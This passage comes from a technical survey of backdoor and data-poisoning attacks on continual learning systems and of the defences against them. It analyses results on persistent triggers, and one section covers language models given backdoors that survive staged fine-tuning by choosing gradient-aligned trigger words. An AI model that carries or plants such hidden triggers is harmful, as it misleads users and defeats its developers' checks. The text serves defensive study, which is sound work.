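Suppose a weight *u* connects a trigger detector inside the network to the attacker's label. If clean images never activated the detector, the backdoor would stay, like the pattern-specific weight described earlier. More realistically, the detector responds faintly to some ordinary corners and edges. Let its response be 1 when the trigger is present and have a mean square of 0.01 on clean images. Any contribution from *u* on a clean image counts as an error. The attacker puts the trigger on 5% of the images in task 1, and all later tasks are clean.

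EWC computes the importance of *u* on the data from task 1, including the triggered images. This gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595. Each clean task pulls *u* towards zero with a strength of only 0.01, then adds 0.01 to the accumulated importance. With λ = 1, the share of *u* left after *d* clean tasks is

0.0595 / (0.0595 + 0.01*d*)

LwF compares outputs on the new images, which hardly activate the detector, so it preserves *u* no more strongly than the clean data pull it towards zero. With λ = 1, each task halves *u*. Replay keeps training the backdoor if the memory contains triggered images. If the memory is clean, no term in the loss preserves the backdoor, and the stored images add to the pull towards zero.

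| Share of *u* left after | 1 clean task | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weight | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EWC | 86% | 75% | 66% | 60% |
| Replay, triggered images in memory | 72% | 56% | 46% | 39% |
| LwF | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| Replay, clean memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The replay rows assume equal memory shares for all earlier tasks, and every row assumes that each task trains to its minimum. Real training stops sooner, and clean data pulls only weakly on *u*, so real backdoors should fade more slowly than in the last two rows. The amount of *u* that remains also depends on the poison rate. At 0.1% poison, EWC would keep 22% of *u* after four clean tasks, and replay with triggered images in memory would keep about 1%.

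### Early attacks on digits

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, attacked an EWC learner that knew which task each test image came from. They used two sequences of five tasks. One had digits with pixels shuffled differently for each task, and the other had a different pair of digits for each task. They left the first task clean. In one or more later tasks, they added copies of 1% of the images, each with a small grey square and a false label. They then put the same square on test images from the first task.

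The reported accuracies are for mixtures of ordinary and triggered test images. The table shows accuracy on the triggered first-task images alone, calculated from the results for the half-and-half mixtures.

| Poisoned tasks | Shuffled digits | Digit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 39% | 54% |
| 4 and 5 | 83% | 54% |
| 5 only | 85% | 54% |

Accuracy on ordinary images from the first task stayed above 96%, so EWC had not forgotten that task in the usual sense. Adding the trigger to more or fewer test images only changes how many of them the model gets wrong, though Umer and colleagues describe this as the attacker controlling how much the model forgets.

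On the digit pairs, 54% is about what guessing would give. Poisoning the last task alone did slightly more harm there. By the calculation above, the difference came from ordinary images, on which accuracy was about two points lower, while accuracy on triggered images was no lower. Umer and colleagues instead attributed the extra harm to the trigger being linked to one false label rather than four.

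Umer and colleagues also argued that EWC retains misinformation for the same reason it retains knowledge. Their experiments don't test this, because the poisoned task was always the last one, so the learner never trained on a clean task afterward. Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, extended the attack to generative replay and photographs, again poisoning as little as 1% of a single task's data.

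Zhong and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive later training. They trained eleven learners on up to ten tasks of shuffled digits, adding a checkerboard patch and a false label to 5% of the images in either the first or the last task. They then measured how often the final model still recognised images with the patch.

When Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first task and then trained deep generative replay on nine clean tasks, it correctly classified almost none of the triggered images from the later tasks. When they poisoned the last task instead, its accuracy on triggered images from earlier tasks fell by only about 30%. They attribute this difference to competition between the trigger and the ordinary features. The learner protects a trigger from the first task while it learns everything else, but by the time a trigger arrives in the last task, the learner is already protecting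 the ordinary features of the old tasks.

Poisoning 0.1% of the first task, or about 60 images, was enough to reduce EWC's average accuracy on triggered images to 14.5%, roughly 80 points below that of an unattacked learner. In the one-weight example, EWC would keep only 11% of *u* after nine clean tasks at this poison rate, so the clean digits probably activated the trigger's features much less than the example assumes. All ten tasks also shared the same ten labels, so the attacker's chosen label stayed in use throughout.

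The generator in deep generative replay helped the backdoor spread. After an attack on a first task of zeros and ones, it also drew the patch on twos and threes, which came from a clean task. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that generators reproduce fixed patterns well. XdG was the most resistant learner. It assigns each task a random subset of the network's neurons and requires the task's identity at test time.

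An attacker who could poison several tasks needed fewer poisoned images. Poisoning 1% of each of three tasks (1,800 images in total) worked about as well as poisoning 5% of one task (3,000 images), or better. Zhong and colleagues also point out that if each of ten tasks has a 30% chance of being poisoned, the chance that at least one is poisoned is 97%.

The backdoors were weaker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Because the learners did poorly on these photographs, Zhong and colleagues suspect that the learners forgot the backdoor along with much else, and expect better learners to be more vulnerable. Another possible reason is that patches resembling a checkerboard are more common in photographs than in digits, so clean training would change the weights that detect the checkerboard.

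### Attacks designed to last

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) tested whether ordinary backdoors survive later training on photographs. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, told the learner which task each image came from and planted the trigger in task 1. They tried a fixed patch, a changing patch and a clean-label trigger. With LwF, all three attacks failed on a sample dog photograph after two or three new tasks. Heat maps showed that the pixels with the most influence on the answer shifted from the trigger to the dog's face.

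With LwF, the three attacks still averaged 73% to 75% success across the five tasks, but these averages are compatible with complete failure from the fourth task on if the success rate included images already in the target class. Each task has only two classes, so a model that ignored the trigger would then score about 50%. An attack that always worked in the first three tasks and had no effect in the last two would average about 80%.

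Guo and colleagues also measured weight drift on pairs of digits. On their scale, the weights moved less in the learners they class as regularization-based (5.46 on average) than in replay learners (9.21). Of the examples they give, EWC's weights moved least, at 3.93. This supports the prediction that penalties protect the weights that carry a backdoor, but they compared ordinary backdoors only in LwF and deep generative replay, not in EWC, for which the prediction is strongest. In deep generative replay, the attacks failed on the sample photograph at tasks 2 to 4, about as soon as in LwF.

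Two attacks are designed to make a backdoor survive later training. In the blind attack, malicious code alters the loss during every task. In the latent attack, the attacker controls the training of one task and puts the backdoor in the neurons that matter most to that task. Both attackers have more power than a data supplier, who cannot alter the loss or choose which neurons learn the trigger.

The latent attack relies on important neurons changing little. Guo and colleagues checked this with A-GEM, a replay learner that adjusts any update that would raise the average loss on its stored examples. Over four later tasks, the weights of 200 neurons important to task 1 changed by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.36 for 200 random neurons. A backdoor in random neurons began to fail at task 2. A-GEM has no penalty on weight changes, so the important neurons probably changed little because the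 tasks used mostly different neurons, with no two tasks sharing more than 6.4% of the neurons they used.

The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with a standard network, ResNet18. The last column compares accuracy on ordinary images without an attack and with the latent attack.

| Learner | Latent attack | Blind attack | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalty, distillation or separate neurons** | | | |
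| EWC | 90% | 95% | 86% → 82% |
| SI | 90% | 95% | 81% → 80% |
| LwF | 90% | 95% | 88% → 83% |
| XdG | 82% | 89% | 86% → 78% |
| **Replay** | | | |
| A-GEM | 93% | 92% | 91% → 88% |
| Deep generative replay | 89% | 94% | 64% → 63% |

The two families do about equally badly, but they may not be equally vulnerable, because Guo and colleagues spread the latent backdoor over more neurons in replay learners to compensate for their greater drift. XdG again has the lowest rates, but an attacker who controls training bypasses most of the protection it gave against poisoned data.

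They plotted attack success after each task as curves. The next table gives the ranges for latent attacks that began at different points in the task sequence.

| Learner and data | Success across tasks | Average drop per task |
|---|---|---|
| EWC, digit pairs | 89% to 99% | Under 2% |
| EWC, shuffled digits | 81% to 97% | Under 1.4% |
| A-GEM, digit pairs | 94% to 98% | Under 0.8% |
| A-GEM, shuffled digits | 89% to 93% | 0.8% |

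The backdoor seems to fade faster in EWC than in A-GEM, the opposite of what the drift measurements suggest, though the adjustment for replay learners may explain this. A drop of 1.4 points per task would add up to 14 points over ten tasks, so "persistent" here means slow to fade. The digit results also need some caution because Guo and colleagues describe the trigger as a square of pixels set to 0, which normally means black, and the corners of unshuffled digits are already black.

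The attack also worked with less artificial triggers. It succeeded 86% of the time against LwF and 82% against deep generative replay when the trigger was an orange ball in the photograph. A text classifier trained with XdG classified hockey posts as baseball when they contained a baseball player's name. The success rate for that attack averaged 93.4% over ten tasks and was 85% after the last task.

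### When all the classes share one classifier

A backdoor survives more easily when the model is told which task each input belongs to. If each task has its own output layer, training on later tasks does not change the output layer for task 1. In class-incremental learning, the model must distinguish new classes from old ones, so later training is more likely to change the neurons that the old classes use.

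*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026) reports that the neurons critical to a task do not stay stable in class-incremental learning, though the strongest earlier attack relied on that stability. It reports that a set of subspaces in the shallow layers, which process the image first, does stay stable. A subspace here is a group of directions in which a layer's features can vary, and it can stay fixed while individual neurons change.

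The paper's attack, PBTO, uses a substitute model trained on a sequence of stand-in tasks. It searches for one trigger that works on every version of that model during training, and links the trigger to the shallow layers. PBTO's final success rate stayed high on all the benchmarks, while representative earlier attacks weakened substantially.

Guo and colleagues' measurements seem to conflict with this. In five of their six learners, earlier layers changed more than later ones. LwF's first layer changed most, and only EWC had the expected stable early layers. Both findings can be true, because a layer's weights can change a lot overall while a few directions within it stay fixed. The measurements also come from a small fully connected network trained on digits. General edge and texture features in an image network may well be more stable, since they are needed to recognize almost every new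 class.

Attacks that don't involve poisoning give some indirect evidence of drift. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* computes one small perturbation on a model that knows ten classes, then applies it to test images as the model learns 90 more. The perturbation exploits features the model already has, so how much it weakens shows how far those features have moved. Existing attacks often weakened considerably after only 30 new classes.

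One of these was MI-FGSM, which Perla and colleagues used in their black-box attack. Its average success over all ten stages on CIFAR-100 was 7% for a network without protection against forgetting, 13% for plain replay, 18% for iCaRL, 37% for DER and 44% for PodNet, which uses distillation. The average includes the first model, before any updates, which can contribute up to ten points, so the unprotected network's 7% could come almost entirely from that model. The paper cites dark DER but lists its DER among methods that expand the network, so the 37% probably belongs to expandable DER. Its frozen extractors would explain why an old perturbation keeps working. DER and PodNet also had the highest rates on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, at 26% and 68%.

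These results support the idea that protecting old features also protects attacks that depend on them. But a backdoor can behave differently because its trigger may use features that clean images rarely activate.

### Learners built on a frozen network

Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025), in *Attack on Prompt*, attacked six class-incremental learners that store no exemplars before structural invariant anchoring was presented as the first persistent, targeted backdoor attack in class-incremental learning. These learners keep a large pretrained image network frozen and train a classifier and a pool of prompts, which are short lists of numbers that the program adds to the network's input. In L2P, the simplest of the six, each prompt has a key, and the program selects the prompts whose keys best match the image's features.

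The attacker supplies the images for one class, cannot see the model and cannot change labels. The attack steers triggered images towards prompts that lead to the attacker's class. To make the backdoor last, the attacker computes the trigger against a substitute learner that keeps training on new data, so the trigger has to work on a changing model. Poisoning 25 images in the first task, or 0.1% of the full training set, gave these success rates on 200 classes of ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects:

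| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| L2P-PGP | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.0% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |

The backdoor succeeds less often as the task sequence gets longer, and the drop is largest for CODA-Prompt. CODA-Prompt uses a weighted mixture of all its prompts, so the clean prompts still influence how it classifies an image containing the trigger. For L2P, the attack success rate was 99.6% when the target class arrived in the first of ten tasks and 99.9% when it arrived in the last, so L2P forgot little of the backdoor during later tasks.

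Some backdoors faded even though the network was frozen. On bird photographs split into five tasks, an earlier clean-label attack called Narcissus worked well after the first task but then weakened. By the end, its average success rate was about 14% against L2P and 43% against DualPrompt, compared with almost 100% for the new attack. The prompts and the classifier keep changing, so freezing protects only the part of the backdoor stored in the frozen weights.

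Nguyen and colleagues also tested their triggers on learners that had never trained on poison, a control that other persistence studies should copy. When the trigger was computed with the usual loss function, a clean L2P learner put 74% of triggered images in the attacker's class, and a clean DualPrompt learner did so for 34% to 97%, depending on the number of tasks. Because such a trigger works without a backdoor, its continued success would not show that a backdoor had survived. With the loss function they chose instead, the rate was 0%. However, they made the trigger three times stronger at test time than in training, which probably helped it survive.

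### Language models fine-tuned in stages

Someone who publishes a pretrained model can plant a backdoor in it before a user trains it further. This attacker usually doesn't know the later tasks. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats* that earlier attacks on pretrained models work less well without that knowledge.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with three small language models. The backdoor made a model refuse to answer when the trigger words followed a request to judge a text's sentiment. The researchers then fine-tuned each model twice on clean data, first on the same sentiment task and then on mathematics and programming. In the second round, they also replayed clean sentiment examples. The table shows the backdoor's success rate at release, after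 the first round and after the second.

| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet: fixed rare words | 100 → 70 → 10% | 46 → 0 → 0% | 87 → 4 → 2% |
| BadNet-CE: words chosen for their immediate effect | 100 → 91 → 15% | 100 → 4 → 17% | 100 → 77 → 29% |
| BadEdit: direct changes to weights | 69 → 48 → 51% | 53 → 54 → 52% | 49 → 53 → 55% |
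| P-Trojan: words chosen to last | 100 → 100 → 99% | 100 → 100 → 100% | 100 → 100 → 100% |

A backdoor's high success rate at release did not reliably indicate that it would persist. BadNet-CE started at 100% in all three models and ended below 30%, while BadEdit started much lower and lost little.

P-Trojan chooses trigger words for which learning the backdoor and learning the clean task push the model in similar directions. If *g*_c and *g*_b are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, a small training step of size η on clean data changes the backdoor loss by about

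−η · *g*_b · *g*_c

When the two gradients point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to know which other tasks will follow, as long as users try to keep the model good at the original task.

Cui and colleagues compared three ways of running the second round on the larger Qwen model, all after a P-Trojan attack:

| Second round | Backdoor success | Sentiment accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Programming accuracy |
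|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full update, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| Clean data replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| Freezing part of the model | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

As expected, freezing preserved the backdoor and performance on the sentiment task, but it greatly reduced performance on programming. With replay, the backdoor survived better than without it, even though the replayed examples contained no triggers. This contradicts the simple prediction that a clean memory dilutes a backdoor. The alignment of the gradients explains the result, because rehearsing the sentiment task also rehearses whatever the attacker has tied to it.

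Ordinary backdoors faded even with clean replay. BadNet and BadNet-CE went through the same second round with the same kind of replay, and both ended with success rates far below those at release. Cui and colleagues did not test these attacks without replay, so it is unclear whether the clean examples sped up the fading, slowed it or had no effect. The comparison of strategies also covers only one model and one attack.

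The alignment measured before fine-tuning can't fully explain persistence either. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for BadNet. Both are positive, so the formula predicts that a small clean step would help both backdoors, but BadNet's success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the first round. The gradients may have become less aligned as training went on. Cui and colleagues also measured the gradients on the final layer's token features, not on the weights that training changes.

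The P-Trojan theorem has a similar limit. It bounds the backdoor loss after an update of size Δ by the loss before the update, plus a term proportional to Δ² and minus a term proportional to Δ times the cosine similarity of the gradients. For small updates, the subtracted term can be larger, and the bound rules out any rise in the backdoor loss. For large updates, the Δ² term is larger even when the gradients are perfectly aligned, so the bound no longer rules out a rise. P-Trojan survived two rounds of fine-tuning, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would survive much longer training.

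## Detecting and undoing poisoned updates

An operator who saves the model before each task can undo a poisoned update by restoring the saved copy, but it is hard to know when to do this. An operator with no old data has to judge an update from the weights and the new data alone, while one with stored examples can also test the model on the old classes and search the memory for poisoned examples.

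### Rolling back when only the weights are kept

Pawlak and colleagues propose a simple routine: save the weights before each task, test the update after training, and if the test flags it, restore the saved weights and skip the task. This requires one extra copy of the model. Their test measures how much a task changed the network's activations, which are the numbers each layer outputs:

1. The operator picks an early task that they trust, with as many classes as the later ones. In the six-task CIFAR-100 split this was task 2, because task 1 has 50 classes.
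2. The program passes that task's images through the network as it was before and after training on them, and averages each layer's activations over the images.
3. It measures the distance between the two averages for each layer and adds the distances up from layer to layer. Plotted against the layer number, the running total rises.
4. It draws a line from the first point of this plot to the last and measures the line's angle above the horizontal.
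5. It repeats this with several random seeds and combines the angles into one threshold, for example by taking the largest.
6. After each later task, it computes the angle in the same way and flags the task if the angle exceeds the threshold.

In a four-layer network, distances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give running totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an angle of 45°. Distances of 1, 2, 2 and 2 give totals of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and an angle of 63°. The slope is the average distance over all layers except the first, so the detector in effect flags any task that changes the activations more than the trusted task did.

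The table shows the results for blur with an LwF learner. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the angles.

| Threshold | Clean tasks accepted | BASE attacks caught | Overall accuracy, BASE | BAIT attacks caught | Overall accuracy, BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle | 97.8% | 80% | 92.3% | 60% | 86.2% |
| 90th percentile | 97.8% | 85% | 93.8% | 70% | 89.2% |
| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 91.1% | 95% | 92.3% | 70% | 84.6% |
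| 75th percentile | 80.0% | 95% | 84.6% | 80% | 80.0% |

BAIT is harder to detect because it blurs only half the classes. Setting the threshold at the 90th percentile gave the best overall accuracy, but Pawlak and colleagues compared thresholds on the same tasks they used to report results, so this advantage may not hold on new data.

The paper describes the test set as 92% clean tasks and 8% poisoned ones, but its published percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. For example, 44 correct decisions on the 45 clean tasks is 97.8%, and adding 12 correct decisions on the poisoned tasks gives 56 out of 65, or 86.2%. The difference matters because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 92% of the time in the first mix and 69% in the second.

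The share of tasks that are poisoned also affects how far an operator can trust an alarm. With the largest angle as the threshold, 16 of the 17 alarms in the BASE test were real. If only 8% of tasks were poisoned, about three in four alarms would be real. With the 75th percentile as the threshold and BAIT, about one in four would be real at that same 8% rate. These estimates are rough because the 97.8% figure is based on a single false alarm.

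The method also needs a trusted task, because an attacker who poisoned task 2 could raise the threshold and let later attacks go undetected. Every clean task in the test was a ten-class subset of CIFAR-100, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would flag clean data that look different, such as photographs from a new camera. The attacker also didn't try to evade the detector. Small changes calculated from the model might move the average activations much less than blur does.

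### Comparing two consecutive updates

A clean task can also change the weights a lot when it repairs earlier damage. In the one-weight example with a fixed penalty of λ = 1, the poisoned task 3 moves the weight from 0 to 5, and the clean task 4 moves it back to 2.5. A detector that uses only the size of the update might flag both updates.

Hu and Duan avoid this with a task-to-task check, which combines the last two updates so that the influence of all earlier tasks cancels out. For the one-weight example, their score is

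*d* = | 2(*w*ₜ − *w*ₜ₋₁) − (*w*ₜ₋₁ − *w*ₜ₋₂) | = | *b*ₜ − *b*ₜ₋₁ |

where *b* is again the weight that fits a task best. If the operator leaves the poison in place, the results are:

| After task | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| Score *d* | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The updates stay large for several tasks while the model recovers, but the score returns to zero as soon as the last two tasks are both clean. For a model with many weights, the formula uses matrices built from the penalty and the curvature of each task's loss. The cancellation is only approximate in a neural network.

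The score is 10 whether the poisoned task comes second in the pair (task 3) or first (task 4), so it doesn't show which of the two is poisoned. The published procedure therefore discards both and restores the model from before the pair, which often loses a clean task along with the poisoned one.

The score is also weak against an attacker who shifts two neighbouring tasks by the same amount, because it is a difference and the two shifts cancel. The check would normally flag the first shifted task on arrival. But after an alarm, the procedure has deleted one of the models it needs for the next comparison, so it accepts the next task unchecked. An attacker who shifts three tasks in a row equally could therefore have the first removed but the other two accepted. A clean fourth task would then raise the alarm, but the rollback would remove only the third and fourth. Hu and Duan chose the poisoned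 tasks at random, so their experiments don't deliberately test this pattern.

In those experiments, which had ten shifted tasks, an alarm went off if the score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. The check identified all the attacks on both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. However, the shifts on CIFAR-100 were very large, which probably made them easy to detect. As described, the learner in the CIFAR-10 experiment goes back only to the model before the current task, so the results may not include the loss from discarding two tasks. The convergence guarantee for infrequent attacks uses a different threshold, which the operator calculates from the noise in the data and the length of the sequence.

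For a model with *p* weights, the check stores 3*p*² + 2*p* numbers. The CIFAR-100 classifier has 76,800 weights, not counting biases, so this comes to almost 18 billion numbers, or about 71 gigabytes. In their experiments, Hu and Duan kept only the diagonal of each matrix, which reduces the total to 5*p* numbers, or about 1.5 megabytes.

The check assumes that consecutive tasks have similar best weights. The tasks used to test it were random samples of the same classes, which suits this assumption. In class-incremental learning, every task brings new classes, and clean tasks could differ enough to hide an attack or cause false alarms. Pawlak and colleagues' detector has been tested in this setting, but only on a small scale.

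### A penalty against noise in every task

If an attacker poisons nearly every task, discarding suspicious tasks leaves the model almost nothing to learn from. For attacks that add bounded, zero-mean noise throughout, Hu and Duan propose a penalty that makes the model respond less to the noise. They apply it to every task without trying to detect which ones are poisoned.

In their linear model, one can divide the weights into separate directions. In each direction, the learner moves some fraction *x* of the way from the old value to the value that the new data suggest. The expected squared error afterwards is

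(1 − *x*)² *R* + *x*² (*s* + *m*) / *g*

*R* is the error before the task, *s* is the variance of the ordinary noise, *m* is the share of the attacker's budget spent on this direction, and *g* is the amount of information the new data carry about that direction.

Suppose *R*, *s* and *g* are all 1. Without an attack, the best choice is *x* = ½, which halves the error from 1 to 0.5. If the attacker uses a budget of 4 on this task, the same choice raises the error to 1.5, and the learner would have done better to skip the task. Reducing *x* to 1/6 gives an error of 0.83 under the same attack, so the model still improves a little. But if there is no attack, *x* = 1/6 leaves an error of 0.72 instead of 0.5.

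The defence first strengthens the penalty in directions with little information, where the attacker's noise usually does the most damage, and extends it to more directions as the attacker's budget grows. In the example, a direction with *g* = 100 would still move 99% of the way to the new value.

In simulated linear tasks, the error shrank faster with this penalty than with the standard accumulating one. On CIFAR-100, with all 100 tasks under attack, the defended learner was more accurate than EWC and the tested version of iCaRL, although only a linear classifier was trained. The formula also requires the attacker's budget as an input, which a real operator would have to guess.

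The task-to-task check thus suits large changes to a few tasks, and the robust penalty suits noise spread over many. Neither gives a guarantee against attacks that shift a steady fraction of tasks, and the limit theorem rules out such a guarantee. An operator won't know which attack to expect, but Hu and Duan tested the two defences separately.

### Screening the new images

Rejecting a whole task discards clean data if the attacker poisoned only a small part of it. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* describes a defence that screens individual images and stores none of them. It extracts features from each image with a frozen pretrained network, then uses them to divide each class into two clusters. Images with the same trigger tend to have similar features, so the defence sets aside the more compact cluster and keeps the other. If the smaller cluster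 holds more than 35% of the class and the class isn't unusually large, the defence keeps the whole class.

It then trains a small module for the new task on the images it kept. Each suspicious image gets a new label from whichever task's module is most confident about it. The image rejoins the training set only if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the average of that class. This lets the learner recover clean images that the clustering removed and use some poisoned ones with corrected labels.

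The recovery step is important because the program judges clusters by compactness rather than size. If most images in a clean class look alike and a minority are unusual, the program could set the majority aside. The method would also do little against Pawlak and colleagues' BASE attack, which leaves no clean cluster to keep.

Unlike some other defences for continual learners, this one was tested against actual poisoning, using three backdoor attacks. The paper reports better results than strong baselines, but the baselines' own results varied widely. On CIFAR-100, a simple backdoor called BadNets succeeded 40.7% of the time against undefended DER++ and 0.8% of the time against undefended ER-ACE. On Tiny ImageNet, a backdoor aimed at stable neurons succeeded 68.1% of the time against ER-ACE. Each figure comes from a single run. If an attack rarely succeeds without a defence, a low success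 rate with the defence is weak evidence that the defence works.

### What stored examples add

Exemplars let an operator track accuracy on earlier tasks, which Han and colleagues point out is impossible without old data. The test is more reliable if the operator keeps some exemplars out of training. Before task 4 of the CIFAR-100 split, a memory of 2,000 images holds 28 per class, so setting aside five per class gives 350 test images. At about 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the 13-point loss that BASE caused in LwF would be easy to see. The operator would still have to allow for ordinary forgetting. For a single earlier task of ten classes, the standard error would be about seven points.

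The operator needs clean images of the new classes from another source to detect damage confined to those classes, such as the damage blur does to the learner with a buffer.

The operator can also inspect stored images for poisoning, but simple filters can fail. An outlier filter caught only 7.8% of *PACOL*'s poisoned images. Kang and colleagues report that their attack on generative replay withstands strong defences.

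Some methods described as robust address a threat other than poisoned training data. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defends against small changes to test images. The method attacks each new image in ten steps, counts how many steps fool the model, and stores a random selection of the images with low counts. It also adjusts the output scores so that training on altered images does less damage to performance on old classes.

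This selection rule could even make poisoned images more likely to be stored. Once a network has learned a strong backdoor, it may label triggered images very confidently, which would make them hard to attack and so eligible for storage. Mi and colleagues didn't test this. They did test standard adversarial training, in which the learner trains on altered images. With plain replay and a buffer of 200 images on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on altered test images from 0.3% to 17.9% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 48.8% to 28.2%. Their additions are meant to reduce this loss.

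In *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, Umer and Polikar (2024) tested a defence for replay learners against backdoor poisoning. An attacker usually makes the trigger too faint for people to notice, so the defender trains the model on a random visible pattern as a decoy, which overpowers the fainter trigger. The model can then classify triggered images correctly without the defender having to find them or know what the trigger looks like. The method considerably improved robustness on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with both stored and generated examples. It relies on the trigger being faint, so it would probably work less well against a visible one, and it isn't designed for a blurred task with no trigger.

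An operator who finds poison in the memory can delete it and retrain from scratch on the remaining exemplars, but this loses a lot of accuracy. Results for GDumb, which trains a new network on the buffer alone, give a rough estimate of the loss. With 2,000 clean images, Pawlak and colleagues measured 66.9% for GDumb on CIFAR-10 and 20.4% on CIFAR-100, while the learner that kept its weights and used the same size of buffer scored 79.1% and 47.4%. Restoring saved clean weights and then replaying the clean exemplars should work better, if such weights exist.

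### Removing a task after later ones

Rolling back to a model saved before an old attack also discards everything learned since. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026) adapted unlearning to continual learners that use a fixed penalty on changes to the previous weights.

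Their more accurate method stores each task's change to the weights and the curvature of that task's loss. To remove a task, the program calculates how much of the task's change remains after the later tasks and subtracts that amount. In the one-weight example, task 3 moved the weight by 5 and each later task halves what remains of that change, so 1.25 remains after task 5. Subtracting this returns the weight to 0, exactly where it would have been without task 3.

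In a neural network the result is approximate. Hu and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into 30 tasks and trained a three-layer classifier on top of a pretrained network. They compared the unlearned weights with the weights from retraining on the remaining tasks:

| Method | Time | Peak GPU memory | Distance from retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 951 s | 932 MB | 0 |
| Correction with detailed curvature (Gauss–Newton) | 269 s | 5,679 MB | 0.0087 |
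| Correction with diagonal curvature | 284 s | 1,130 MB | 0.0094 |
| Diagonal curvature, older records deleted | 278 s | 1,114 MB | 0.0451 |
| No correction, relying on natural forgetting | 261 s | 974 MB | 0.0835 |

The correction is about nine times closer to retraining than natural forgetting is, takes less than a third as long as retraining, and needs no old images. But errors build up when removal requests arrive out of order. With detailed curvature, removing the same tasks out of order left about twice the final error of removing them in order. An operator who removes a recent poisoned task and then discovers an older one would face this problem.

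The method was designed for privacy requests and tested on removing ordinary tasks, not poisoned ones. Poison could be harder to remove, because the calculation treats the loss as roughly quadratic near the current weights. Part of the error bound grows with the square of the distance between the models with and without the removed tasks, so a task that moved the weights far would leave a larger error. The operator also has to know which task to remove.

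Other work suggests that removal may not last. Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, found that conventional unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the tasks the learner should have kept, and that removed tasks resurfaced during later training. Their alternative uses a second network to generate the weights for each task, which allows removal without the old data. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that each removal restricts the directions in which the weights can later move, so later removals work less well and forgotten information can return. If poison can also return, an operator would have to keep testing for an attack after removing it.

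### The cost of a defence

Skipping a poisoned task lowers average accuracy even when the alarm is correct. On CIFAR-100, LwF without an attack ends with 61.7% on task 4. Skipping that task reduces this to zero and lowers the average over six tasks by 10.3 points, compared with 9.7 for BASE. Rollback would protect the older classes but might not improve the average, unless the other tasks gained from competing with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, skipping the poisoned task lowers the average by about 10 points, compared with 2.7 for BASE and 14.5 for BAIT. It would be better to hold the update back and request a second delivery of the data, if the supplier or someone else can provide one.

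A false alarm also makes the learner lose a task, without stopping an attack. In a sequence with 92 clean tasks, Pawlak and colleagues' detector would wrongly reject about two with the largest angle as its threshold and about 18 with the 75th percentile. The lower threshold would catch more attacks, but the learner would lose about a fifth of its clean tasks.

*Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar Free Continual Learning* (2024) lists legal concerns under rules such as the European Union's GDPR among the drawbacks of storing examples. The store also needs protection because, as Ariffin and colleagues note, an attacker could break into it or into the system that labels its contents. Checksums would reveal changes made to an image after it was stored, but not poison already in it.

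Saved models reveal less than photographs, but they create a similar duty for the operator. If a person asks for their data to be deleted, a model saved before the deletion may still contain traces of it. The operator might then have to correct or delete that model too, and deleting it would leave one fewer version to roll back to.
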